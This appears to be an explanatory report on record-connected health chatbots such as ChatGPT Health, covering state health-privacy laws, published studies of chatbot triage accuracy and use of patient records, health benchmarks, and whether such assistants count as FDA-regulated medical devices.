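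The first argument for coverage is the provision's text, which applies to any business that offers software that maintains medical information so that people can manage it, even if the business's other products have nothing to do with medicine. Health in ChatGPT fits that description fairly well, since it retrieves, keeps and updates hospital records and lets users correct a list of their conditions. OpenAI says the product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, but software qualifies if it lets people manage their own medical information.

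OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to answer questions and that storing records is incidental. On that view, the intermediary that fetches and organizes the records fits the provision better than the chatbot. The legislature also added separate provisions for mental health apps in 2022 and reproductive health apps in 2023, but none for chatbots. It arguably would not have needed those additions if the 2014 provision already covered every app that holds health information.

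The Flo case offers some support for a narrow reading. The users had also sued Flo under this act, and during the trial Judge Donato said the claim seemed to have "an insurmountable problem." The evidence did not show that Flo was a provider, that its users were patients, or that their answers were medical information. Flo settled before he ruled, so this was only a remark. It also depended on facts that differ for a connected record. The act defines medical information as identifiable information that a provider holds or that comes from one. Flo's users typed in their cycle dates themselves, but a hospital created the hemoglobin A1c result that ChatGPT retrieves, and the person it describes is that hospital's patient.

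The same reasoning can explain the later amendments. They expanded the definition of medical information to include what people tell mental health and reproductive health apps, which the original definition covered poorly. Records from hospitals did not need this change.

California's attorney general has read the act broadly. In 2020 the office accused the fertility app Glow of violating it through poor security, and Glow settled for $250,000. In 2022 the office reminded health apps that the act could apply to them. Neither statement concerned a general-purpose chatbot. The act's text probably covers linked hospital records. It probably doesn't cover symptoms that someone types into an ordinary chat, because no provider supplied that information, unless the chatbot company itself counts as one.

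### The same patient in three states

The same federal rules apply whether the patient with an A1c of 6.8 percent lives in Seattle, Los Angeles, or a state with only a general consumer protection law, but the state rules vary a great deal.

| | Washington | California | State without such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a chat about the result | Probably requires opt-in consent | OpenAI's opt-out; express authorization if the medical act applies | OpenAI's opt-out |
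| Giving the result to an advertiser | Requires separate consent, or signed authorization for a sale | User can opt out; authorization required if the medical act applies | Mainly the ban on deceptive practices |
| Deletion | Legal right that also reaches recipients | Legal right with more exceptions | The company's own promise |
| Suing the company | Requires a loss of money or property | $5,000 for wiretapping; $1,000 for negligent release if the medical act applies | Usually requires deception and a loss |

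The Los Angeles patient is also protected by the California Consumer Privacy Act, a general privacy law that lets people delete their data, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. The state enforces most of it, and individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general accused it of continuing to share data with advertisers after readers had opted out. The data included article titles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis.

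This law exempts information that the medical confidentiality act governs. A ruling that the confidentiality act covers ChatGPT would therefore give patients stronger protection against the sharing of their records, but might take away their right to have them deleted.

In California, a patient's claim also depends on how the data leaves the company. If a tracker captures a question as the patient types it, the patient may have a wiretap claim. If the company instead compiles a list of people with diabetes a month later and uploads it to an ad platform, as the FTC says Hims & Hers did with lists of its customers, there may be no interception. The patient would be harmed just as much, but the $5,000 would be much harder to win. Washington's act treats both the tracker's capture and the later upload as sharing.

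In the third state, the patient depends heavily on public officials, who can still do a lot when a company has broken a promise. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers* (Picchi, 2026) reports that Meta faced that order in October 2026 after a jury found it had deceived consumers for years about data privacy. The case was not about medical records, but it suggests that a state can punish deception without a special health privacy law. A state probably does need one to stop a company that never promised anything.

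### Other states and attempts to override them

Few states have followed Washington in letting individuals sue. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) listed similar laws in Connecticut and Nevada, neither of which allows private suits. It also listed a New York bill that Governor Kathy Hochul later vetoed, in December 2025.

Virginia's narrower law has, since July 2025, required businesses to get consent before they obtain, share or sell information about a person's reproductive or sexual health, and individuals can sue under it. A patient there could sue if a business shared a pregnancy test result from a connected record without consent, but the law wouldn't cover an A1c (blood sugar) result.

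Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data, even if the person agrees. Companies may collect such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. The ban on sales is stricter than Washington's law, which allows them with the person's signed permission, but only the state can enforce Maryland's law. Connecticut expanded its law in July 2026 and now requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

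HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in place, so the main threat to them comes from efforts to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, and the government would have to convince a judge. Washington's act and California's medical confidentiality act would also be hard to challenge as AI laws, because they apply to anyone who handles health data in the ways they describe, with or without AI. Congress could override them directly, and some federal privacy bills would do so.

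## Tests of the medical advice: what goes wrong and whether records help

A company can comply with every privacy law and still give its users bad medical advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbots judge the urgency of symptoms, cites a KFF poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Some of them will presumably delay seeing a provider if the chatbot says they can wait.

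Researchers have tested AI assistants' medical advice many times, but mostly by typing in invented cases. There is much less evidence about assistants that read a patient's actual records.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

On January 9, 2026, two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judges how urgently someone needs care, which is called triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Three doctors decided whether the patient in each case should stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. In half of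 the cases, they accepted either of two neighboring answers.

The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. They collected 960 answers across the 16 combinations. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time.

In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency room. This is the source of the widely reported 52 percent figure. Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, meningitis,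 a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health told those patients to go to the emergency room in all 128 answers. If the added cases had counted toward the main result, the error rate would have been about one in six.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, his blood also contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe out more carbon dioxide than normal, so a raised level in the blood suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating well," but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

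ChatGPT Health also erred in the other direction. It recommended medical care in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could safely have stayed home, though it never sent them to the emergency room. Test results made a large difference here, as figures from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* show for the cases with one right answer:

| Right answer | Correct without test results | Correct with test results |
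|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 5% | 66% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 89% | 97% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 68% | 86% |
| Go to the emergency room | 53% | 44% |

For a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended an unnecessary visit in 13 of 16 answers when given only the symptoms, and in none when also given a negative strep test. Its accuracy on emergencies dropped when lab results were included. That drop could easily be chance, but all five errors about ketoacidosis occurred with lab results, and some of those answers cited the patient's normal potassium and kidney readings as reassuring.

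Misleading remarks mattered mainly in ambiguous cases, where they raised the share of changed answers from 3 to 13 percent. The doctors still accepted nearly all of the changed answers. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few errors to rule one out.

The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when no lab results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. In another scenario, adding lab results made the banner appear more often. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 answers, with no sensible relation to the level of danger.

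### Whether the test was fair

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." She had a point about the design. The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to pick one letter from A to D, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers also thought real patients would not write such prompts. The researchers typed in the details of each case, so they did not test the product's main feature, the link to medical records.

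*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a 2026 Australian study by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same cases. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency of 17 percent of the emergencies. The rate rose to 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter, the rate was 21 percent.

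The free-text answers about ketoacidosis help explain the difference. When the patient described only symptoms, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The AI graders often scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours." When the same models were asked to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency room every time. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency room.

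Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, and they relied on a single doctor for that check. Their results still make the 52 percent figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. The results are a weaker defense of its answers about asthma, which contained reassuring explanations as well as the wrong letter. A conditional plan also helps only patients who can take the measurement and then act on it.

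### When members of the public ask the questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how people make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Participants then named the conditions they suspected and chose a level of care, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.

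When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

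Information got lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, well below their rate when tested without participants. Many participants then failed to include that condition in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants had to choose among them.

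The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues found that models did well alone but badly when people used them, while the Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health did badly even alone. Much of the difference comes from what they measured, because these models are better at naming an illness than at judging its urgency. Even alone, the models Bean and colleagues tested chose the wrong level of care in over 40 percent of cases, and ChatGPT Health often recognized ketoacidosis and then advised the patient to wait. The Mount Sinai figure of 52 percent also covers only emergencies, whereas Bean and colleagues averaged over ten scenarios of varying urgency.

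Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Current models may well ask better questions, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to how people would do with them. Its findings about testing methods may last longer. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about a scenario's topic, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the scenario right. Simulated patients, played by an AI model, did better than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

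### What a record can fix

Linking a hospital account should help with one of these problems, because patients no longer have to remember every diagnosis and drug or know which ones matter. They still have to report symptoms that are too recent to be in their records.

The best evidence on how much records help comes from Google, which makes the Gemini models and has a commercial interest in the results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 de-identified patient records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a summary of the patient's conditions and medications (about 270 words on average), and with the full clinical notes (almost 13,000 words on average).

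Doctors and other clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average helpfulness score rose from 0.13 without a record to 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. One question was what tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, means. Without the record, Gemini gave a generic list of possible causes. With the record, it could point out that this patient's fast heartbeat was persistent and might be connected to her weight loss and fatigue.

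The clinicians found no significant improvement in safety or accuracy, partly because they already rated the generic answers highly, but an automated grader found small gains across the full set of questions.

The clinicians also found no significant difference in helpfulness between the summary and the full notes, although the automated grader scored the notes higher. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a patient who spends a few minutes typing a list of conditions and medications into a chat might get most of the benefit while keeping years of notes private.

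For the patient with a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent, the useful part of the record might be a single line. Doctors usually confirm diabetes with a second test, so an earlier result of 6.7 would make the diagnosis much more likely. A note about a recent blood transfusion could mean the 6.8 is unreliable.

### What a record can make worse

The most common errors in the Google study were about timing. Gemini treated discontinued drugs as current and described events from years earlier as recent. When one patient asked about care after a skin biopsy, Gemini based its answer on a biopsy from three years before, although the patient had seen doctors since then and was probably asking about a newer one. The automated grader flagged errors of this kind in 2.8 percent of answers that used the summary and 5.7 percent of those that used the full notes, which were longer and gave the model more old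 information to misread.

Gaps in a record caused a different error. When a patient asked about her mammogram and the summary contained no result, Gemini invented one. With the full notes, it correctly said the result was missing. It also sometimes attributed a relative's illness to the patient, and in one answer it multiplied a dose incorrectly and gave too high a daily total.

Gemini also sometimes relied too heavily on the record. It treated physically impossible changes in height and weight, which were probably typing errors, as real. A clinician called its answer about treating skin redness potentially harmful because it covered only causes related to conditions already on the patient's list. The clinicians found the generic answers less useful but unlikely to hurt anyone.

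Sayres and colleagues then had a second AI process review and rewrite the flagged answers, which removed 98 percent of the errors about time. The same automated grader flagged the errors and checked the corrections, so some of the rewritten answers may satisfy the grader without being correct. The result still suggests that these errors can be fixed.

Data from watches and fitness trackers can produce patterns that have nothing to do with the patient's health. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave an early version of ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch readings and asked for a grade (*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It gave his heart health an F, then a D after he linked his medical records. His doctor put him at very low risk of a heart attack.

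ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen he could use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate can run low by an average of 13 percent. His resting heart rate readings also shifted whenever he bought a new watch, but ChatGPT treated them as a reliable signal about his health. When he repeated his question, the grade ranged from F to B, and ChatGPT sometimes failed to recall his age and sex or use his recent blood tests. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings and was working to make the answers more stable.

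Fowler was one user of a product in early testing, and cardiologists don't normally give an overall letter grade. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts his experience with the much better one of a federal health official's daughter, who has a rare disease. Neither story shows how often the product works well. But by repeating his question, Fowler found an inconsistency that someone who asked only once would not notice.

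An assistant's stated confidence is little help in spotting such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 percent of answers, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency. That test did not involve medical records. An answer that cites the patient's own lab results could be even more convincing, whether or not it interprets them correctly.

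The Google researchers did not test what happens when a conversation includes a record that doesn't belong in it, such as when a mother with a linked record asks about her son's rash. This gap has become more relevant since July, when OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use linked records in any conversation.

### What the makers' own tests measure

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health with more than 260 physicians, according to *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Health* (Pennic, 2026). It evaluated health answers with HealthBench, a test it had released in May 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as telling the user to call an ambulance or asking about other medications. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. This is much closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, and a chatbot can earn points for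 asking a question before giving advice.

OpenAI has also reported progress on weaknesses that outside researchers had identified. In June, its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. By July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI said that every GPT-5.6 model had scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder test.

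Some independent results are also encouraging. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT's result looks far better than its January result on asthma, but the two studies used different cases and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much it improved. An 8 percent error rate would still mean many missed warnings if it held across the millions of people who ask ChatGPT about their health.

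*MedRedFlag* (2026) criticizes HealthBench for using synthetic patient questions, which may not contain the dangerous misunderstandings found in real ones. Tests that score a single answer, as HealthBench does, also cannot show whether a chatbot correctly changes its advice when the patient later mentions a new symptom.

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) reviewed eight tests built around personal health data and found that they often assumed clear questions and clean, complete data that stayed consistent over time. Only one included tasks about changes in how people take their medication. A typical hospital record is much messier, and the Google study suggests that outdated entries and gaps are where the models make mistakes.

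None of these scores can establish whether the person reading the answer understood it, followed it or got better.

### What no one has to measure or publish

No federal rule requires the maker of a general-purpose assistant to test its medical advice before release, retest it after changing the model, or publish how often the assistant misses emergencies. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) notes that consumer AI tools mostly fall outside the FDA rules that require evidence that medical devices are safe and effective. The FTC expects companies to have evidence for the health claims in their advertising, but companies generally don't have to publish it, and modest claims need less evidence.

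OpenAI can therefore choose which results to release and when. A reader can learn that GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on the company's own test without learning how often either model misreads a linked record. Outside researchers can test the product, but they work more slowly than the companies. The November study used ChatGPT-5.5, which was already older than the models OpenAI was promoting in July.

Researchers also lack data on how people actually use ChatGPT Health. When the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked the Mount Sinai team for any such evidence, the team replied that it had none. OpenAI has the conversations, and because linked records keep syncing, it could in principle also compare the advice with what happened next, for example by checking whether patients ChatGPT Health told to wait ended up in the hospital. Such a study could reveal more about safety than any invented case, but OpenAI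 would need users' clear consent to analyze some of their most private information.

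## Is a record-connected assistant a medical device? The FDA's January 2026 guidance

The FDA can require the manufacturer of a medical device to follow quality standards, report injuries and, for many devices, get the agency's permission before selling the product. As the FDA itself reads the law, software that tells patients which illness they probably have, or how much of a drug to take, is very likely a medical device. The FDA has chosen not to apply these requirements to ChatGPT, Claude or other general-purpose assistants, even for those uses.

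### What makes software a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," to cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can meet this definition without special hardware.

Two identical products can therefore have different legal status. The FDA's policy on mobile medical apps gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is a medical device if the developer markets it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the developer offers it as a flashlight.

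A company's stated intent does not settle whether its product is a medical device. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA looks for "objective intent," which it can infer from advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The agency can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose.

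When the FDA last revised this rule, it cited many court decisions to defend its approach (Federal Register, 2021). In 1985 a federal appeals court held that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the seller meant them as cocaine substitutes. In 1992 a court rejected a glove manufacturer's argument that it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures, partly because the company's only customer bought them solely for medical use.

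These precedents weaken OpenAI's disclaimer that its health features are "not intended for diagnosis or treatment," but the disclaimer still carries some weight. The incense seller was plainly hiding something. The FDA also accepts that a seller's claims matter more when a product has no physical effect. Its example is honey, which one case treated as a drug because the seller promoted it as a cure. A chatbot's answer has no physical effect either, so OpenAI could argue that its description of the product deserves more weight than a label on synthetic cocaine.

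Under the rule, if the FDA has already cleared a device for one purpose, the device does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it for something else. In a footnote, the FDA limited this protection to products already legally marketed for at least one medical use, so a chatbot that has never been through the FDA's process can't rely on it.

### The general wellness policy

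Health software can fall outside device regulation in two main ways, both of which come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The first is for wellness software. Congress excluded software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that this exclusion is in the statute, whereas wellness products other than software depend on the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules.

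The FDA's policy in *General Wellness* (2026) is somewhat broader than the statutory exclusion. It lets makers of low-risk products mention certain chronic diseases, but only to say that healthy habits may reduce the risk of those diseases or help people live well with them. For example, an app can promote a balanced diet by saying it "may help living well with type 2 diabetes," but it cannot claim to treat obesity or an anxiety disorder.

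An assistant that suggests a bedtime routine or tracks someone's running easily fits this policy. The FDA excludes products whose interface or functions refer to diagnostic thresholds or guide medical treatment. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional about a reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. An assistant that explains that a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent is above the usual threshold for diabetes does not fit the policy, because it names a disease and calls the reading abnormal.

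The FDA wrote that part of the policy mainly for watches and other sensors, so applying it to a chatbot takes some inference. But the statutory exclusion leads to the same result, because telling people that their blood sugar is in the diabetic range is clearly related to diagnosis.

### The exclusion for clinical decision support

The other way out is for software that helps health professionals make decisions. It is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

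1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

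Whether measurements count as medical information or a pattern depends on how often someone takes them. A single blood glucose result from a lab is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern.

Congress relied on health professionals as a safeguard. If the software recommends the wrong drug, a doctor who can see the reasoning has the training to reject it. The FDA defines a health professional as someone with a license, registration or certification to provide care, which excludes nearly all patients. An assistant that advises patients therefore fails both the third and fourth criteria. OpenAI could not meet these criteria by having ChatGPT cite its sources, because the words "health care professional" are in the statute.

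The FDA states in the guidance that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device." Read literally, this is slightly too broad, because software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. Advice about diagnosing or treating a disease has a medical purpose, but a recommendation to go to bed earlier may not.

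Whether software counts as a medical device can depend on who reads its output. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a prediabetes diagnosis and blood glucose results from a patient's record to give a doctor a list of possible next steps, such as more frequent visits. The software is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion, but the exclusion no longer applies if a company gives the same list to the patient. The law is stricter about the version for patients, who are less likely to notice a mistake, although the FDA has not enforced that difference for general-purpose assistants.

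The FDA once planned to treat decision support software for professionals and for patients together. In December 2017 it released a draft called "Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software" and invited comments through a notice in the Federal Register. The draft proposed not to enforce device requirements for low-risk patient software if patients could review the basis for its recommendations. The final guidance of 2022 interpreted the exclusion only for professionals' software and left patient software to the agency's other policies.

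### What changed on January 6, 2026

The FDA replaced its wellness policy and its decision support guidance on January 6, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. It did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. On January 29 the agency reissued the decision support guidance with a minor correction.

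Most of the changes to the decision support guidance concern software for doctors. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Under that version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

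The agency made a similar change for risk scores. It will leave alone software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also relaxed what it expects companies to disclose about how their software reaches a recommendation.

The biggest change to the FDA's policy on wellness products was for wearables. In July 2025 the FDA had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. Under the new policy, a noninvasive wearable that estimates blood pressure or even blood glucose can count as a wellness product if the maker has validated the values and offers them only for wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the new policy "guts" the warning letter.

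The FDA kept the four criteria, which only Congress can change, and its position that software advising patients on medical decisions is a device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concludes that the overall framework for decision support is intact. The agency did not mention chatbots in either document, and it referred to AI only in passing, as one of several methods that decision support software might use.

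Many people nevertheless understood the announcement as a decision about chatbots, because of what FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said on television that day. He said of products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google," that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He added that the FDA would still guard against major safety concerns. His remarks do not change what the statute covers, and OpenAI had not yet launched the product that reads hospital records when he spoke.

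### Five requests with the records attached

The FDA applies the device definition to each function of a product separately, based on what the maker intends that function to do. One unusual question from a user therefore does not turn a chatbot into a device. The table assumes that the maker intends its assistant to handle each request for patients.

| Request | Is the function a device under the statute? | The FDA's published approach |
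|---|---|---|
| Explain what "hemoglobin A1c" means | No | Treats general patient education as outside the definition |
| Summarize ten years of test results | Not if it only organizes them; probably if it interprets them | Treats plain display of results as outside the definition |
| Say whether a symptom needs emergency care | Probably | Does not enforce the rules for some symptom questionnaires |
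| Suggest a dose change | Yes | Lists an insulin dose calculator for patients as a device |
| Name a likely diagnosis | Yes | Does not enforce the rules for some symptom checklists |

Explaining a term is the easiest case. A medical dictionary is not a device, and the Cures Act also excludes software that displays lab results with general background information about the test. This remains true if the assistant uses the patient's record to choose which term to explain. The assistant gives a different kind of answer when it says what the patient's own result means for their health.

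The same exclusion covers a summary that puts ten years of results in order, but not software that the maker intends to interpret them. For example, "Your A1c was 5.6 in 2019 and is 6.8 now" displays data, while "Your results suggest that you have developed diabetes" interprets it. Most patients who ask for a summary want some of both, and a chatbot will usually provide both, so a maker would have the most trouble keeping its product within the exclusion when the product summarizes records.

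An assistant that assesses whether a symptom needs emergency care is estimating how dangerous the condition might be and recommending what the patient should do. The FDA regulates similar software even when doctors use it. The agency's examples of devices include an alarm for stroke or sepsis and a program that indicates whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a specialized hospital. A doctor has little time to check such a recommendation, and a frightened patient at home is even less able to check it.

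But in the 2022 version of its mobile app policy, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives users a symptom questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility. A company could argue that a chatbot does the same thing in conversation. That comparison is reasonably convincing for a few questions about a sore throat, but much less so for what ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai test, where it weighed an asthma patient's blood carbon dioxide level against his ability to speak in full sentences.

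An assistant that suggests a dose change is the clearest case of a device. The FDA's list of devices includes software that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise. The FDA notes that this software is not for a professional and that the decision is urgent. Changing the dose of a blood pressure pill is usually less urgent, but it is still treatment. If an assistant only finds and repeats the doctor's written instructions, it is not suggesting a change, so there is a good argument that it is not a device.

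Naming a likely diagnosis is the first purpose listed in the statutory definition. In its 2022 policy on mobile apps, the FDA also said it would not enforce the rules for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a provider. An assistant that reads someone's full medical history and singles out one illness does considerably more. If the patient also uploads a photo of a mole, the assistant is analyzing what the FDA considers a medical image, even if the patient took the photo for another reason. That analysis would take the function outside the decision support exclusion even if the user were a dermatologist.

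### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

In May 2026, Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, published an essay by Quincy Martin, one of its student fellows, and Alex Peile, a law student. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* concentrates on ChatGPT Health and has five premises:

1. If a product meets the statutory definition of a device, the FDA has authority over it, and the maker is responsible for complying.
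2. The definition depends on intended use. One function intended for diagnosis can be enough, even if another function only supports a healthy lifestyle.
3. The FDA can use any relevant evidence of intent, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it. A disclaimer is therefore not decisive.
4. People will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying mark on their skin to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor.
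5. OpenAI has not built in safeguards that stop them, and this is a choice about the product's design.

Martin and Peile conclude that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms. They say the product is therefore an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should be obligated to act.

The points about the statute and the evidence are sound, and the court decisions on incense and gloves support them. But finding that one function is a device would not force the FDA to regulate everything else ChatGPT does, such as suggesting recipes. When a product has several functions, the agency evaluates the ones that are devices and considers how the others affect them.

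The claim about how people behave is also well supported. By OpenAI's count, so many people ask ChatGPT about health that at least some are very likely looking for a diagnosis.

The argument from missing safeguards is the weakest part, because a company that fails to prevent a use has not necessarily designed its product for that use. By that reasoning, every search engine would be a medical device. In 2021, the FDA described more specific evidence of design, such as a stent sized for a different part of the body from the one its manufacturer named. The agency does take restrictions seriously, though. When it reviews software, it may ignore a medical function that the maker has locked, but the maker must get any necessary permission before unlocking it.

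Martin and Peile could have made a better argument from what OpenAI has built and announced. A chatbot can score points on the company's HealthBench test for telling a user to call an ambulance, and the company has promoted a model as better at recognizing urgent cases. The rule on intended use mentions this kind of evidence, a maker's own statements about a medical task it designed its product to perform.

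OpenAI could reply that these are safety measures, because people will describe their chest pain to a chatbot whether or not the company wants them to. The FDA accepted similar reasoning in 2021, when it said that warning doctors about the safety of an unapproved use would not count as evidence that a company intended that use. It would also be perverse if a company could lower its risk of regulation by leaving its chatbot bad at spotting emergencies. Still, a warning to call an ambulance is easier to defend as a safety measure than a list of likely diagnoses.

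### Replies from general purpose, speech and practicality

People often reply that ChatGPT and Claude are general tools, but that is a poor defense of a feature called Health that imports hospital records and tracks a user's medications. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, argues that the original chatbots fell outside the FDA's rules because companies did not intend them for health care. This is a good defense of ChatGPT as OpenAI released it in 2022, but under the FDA's rules, an intended use can change after a product goes on sale.

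Free the People also complains that the law discourages improvement, since a company that makes its chatbot better at diagnosis increases its legal risk. The complaint has some merit, but it is an argument for changing the law. By making it, Free the People concedes part of the case against the companies, that the law applies to them, because otherwise better diagnosis would not increase their legal risk.

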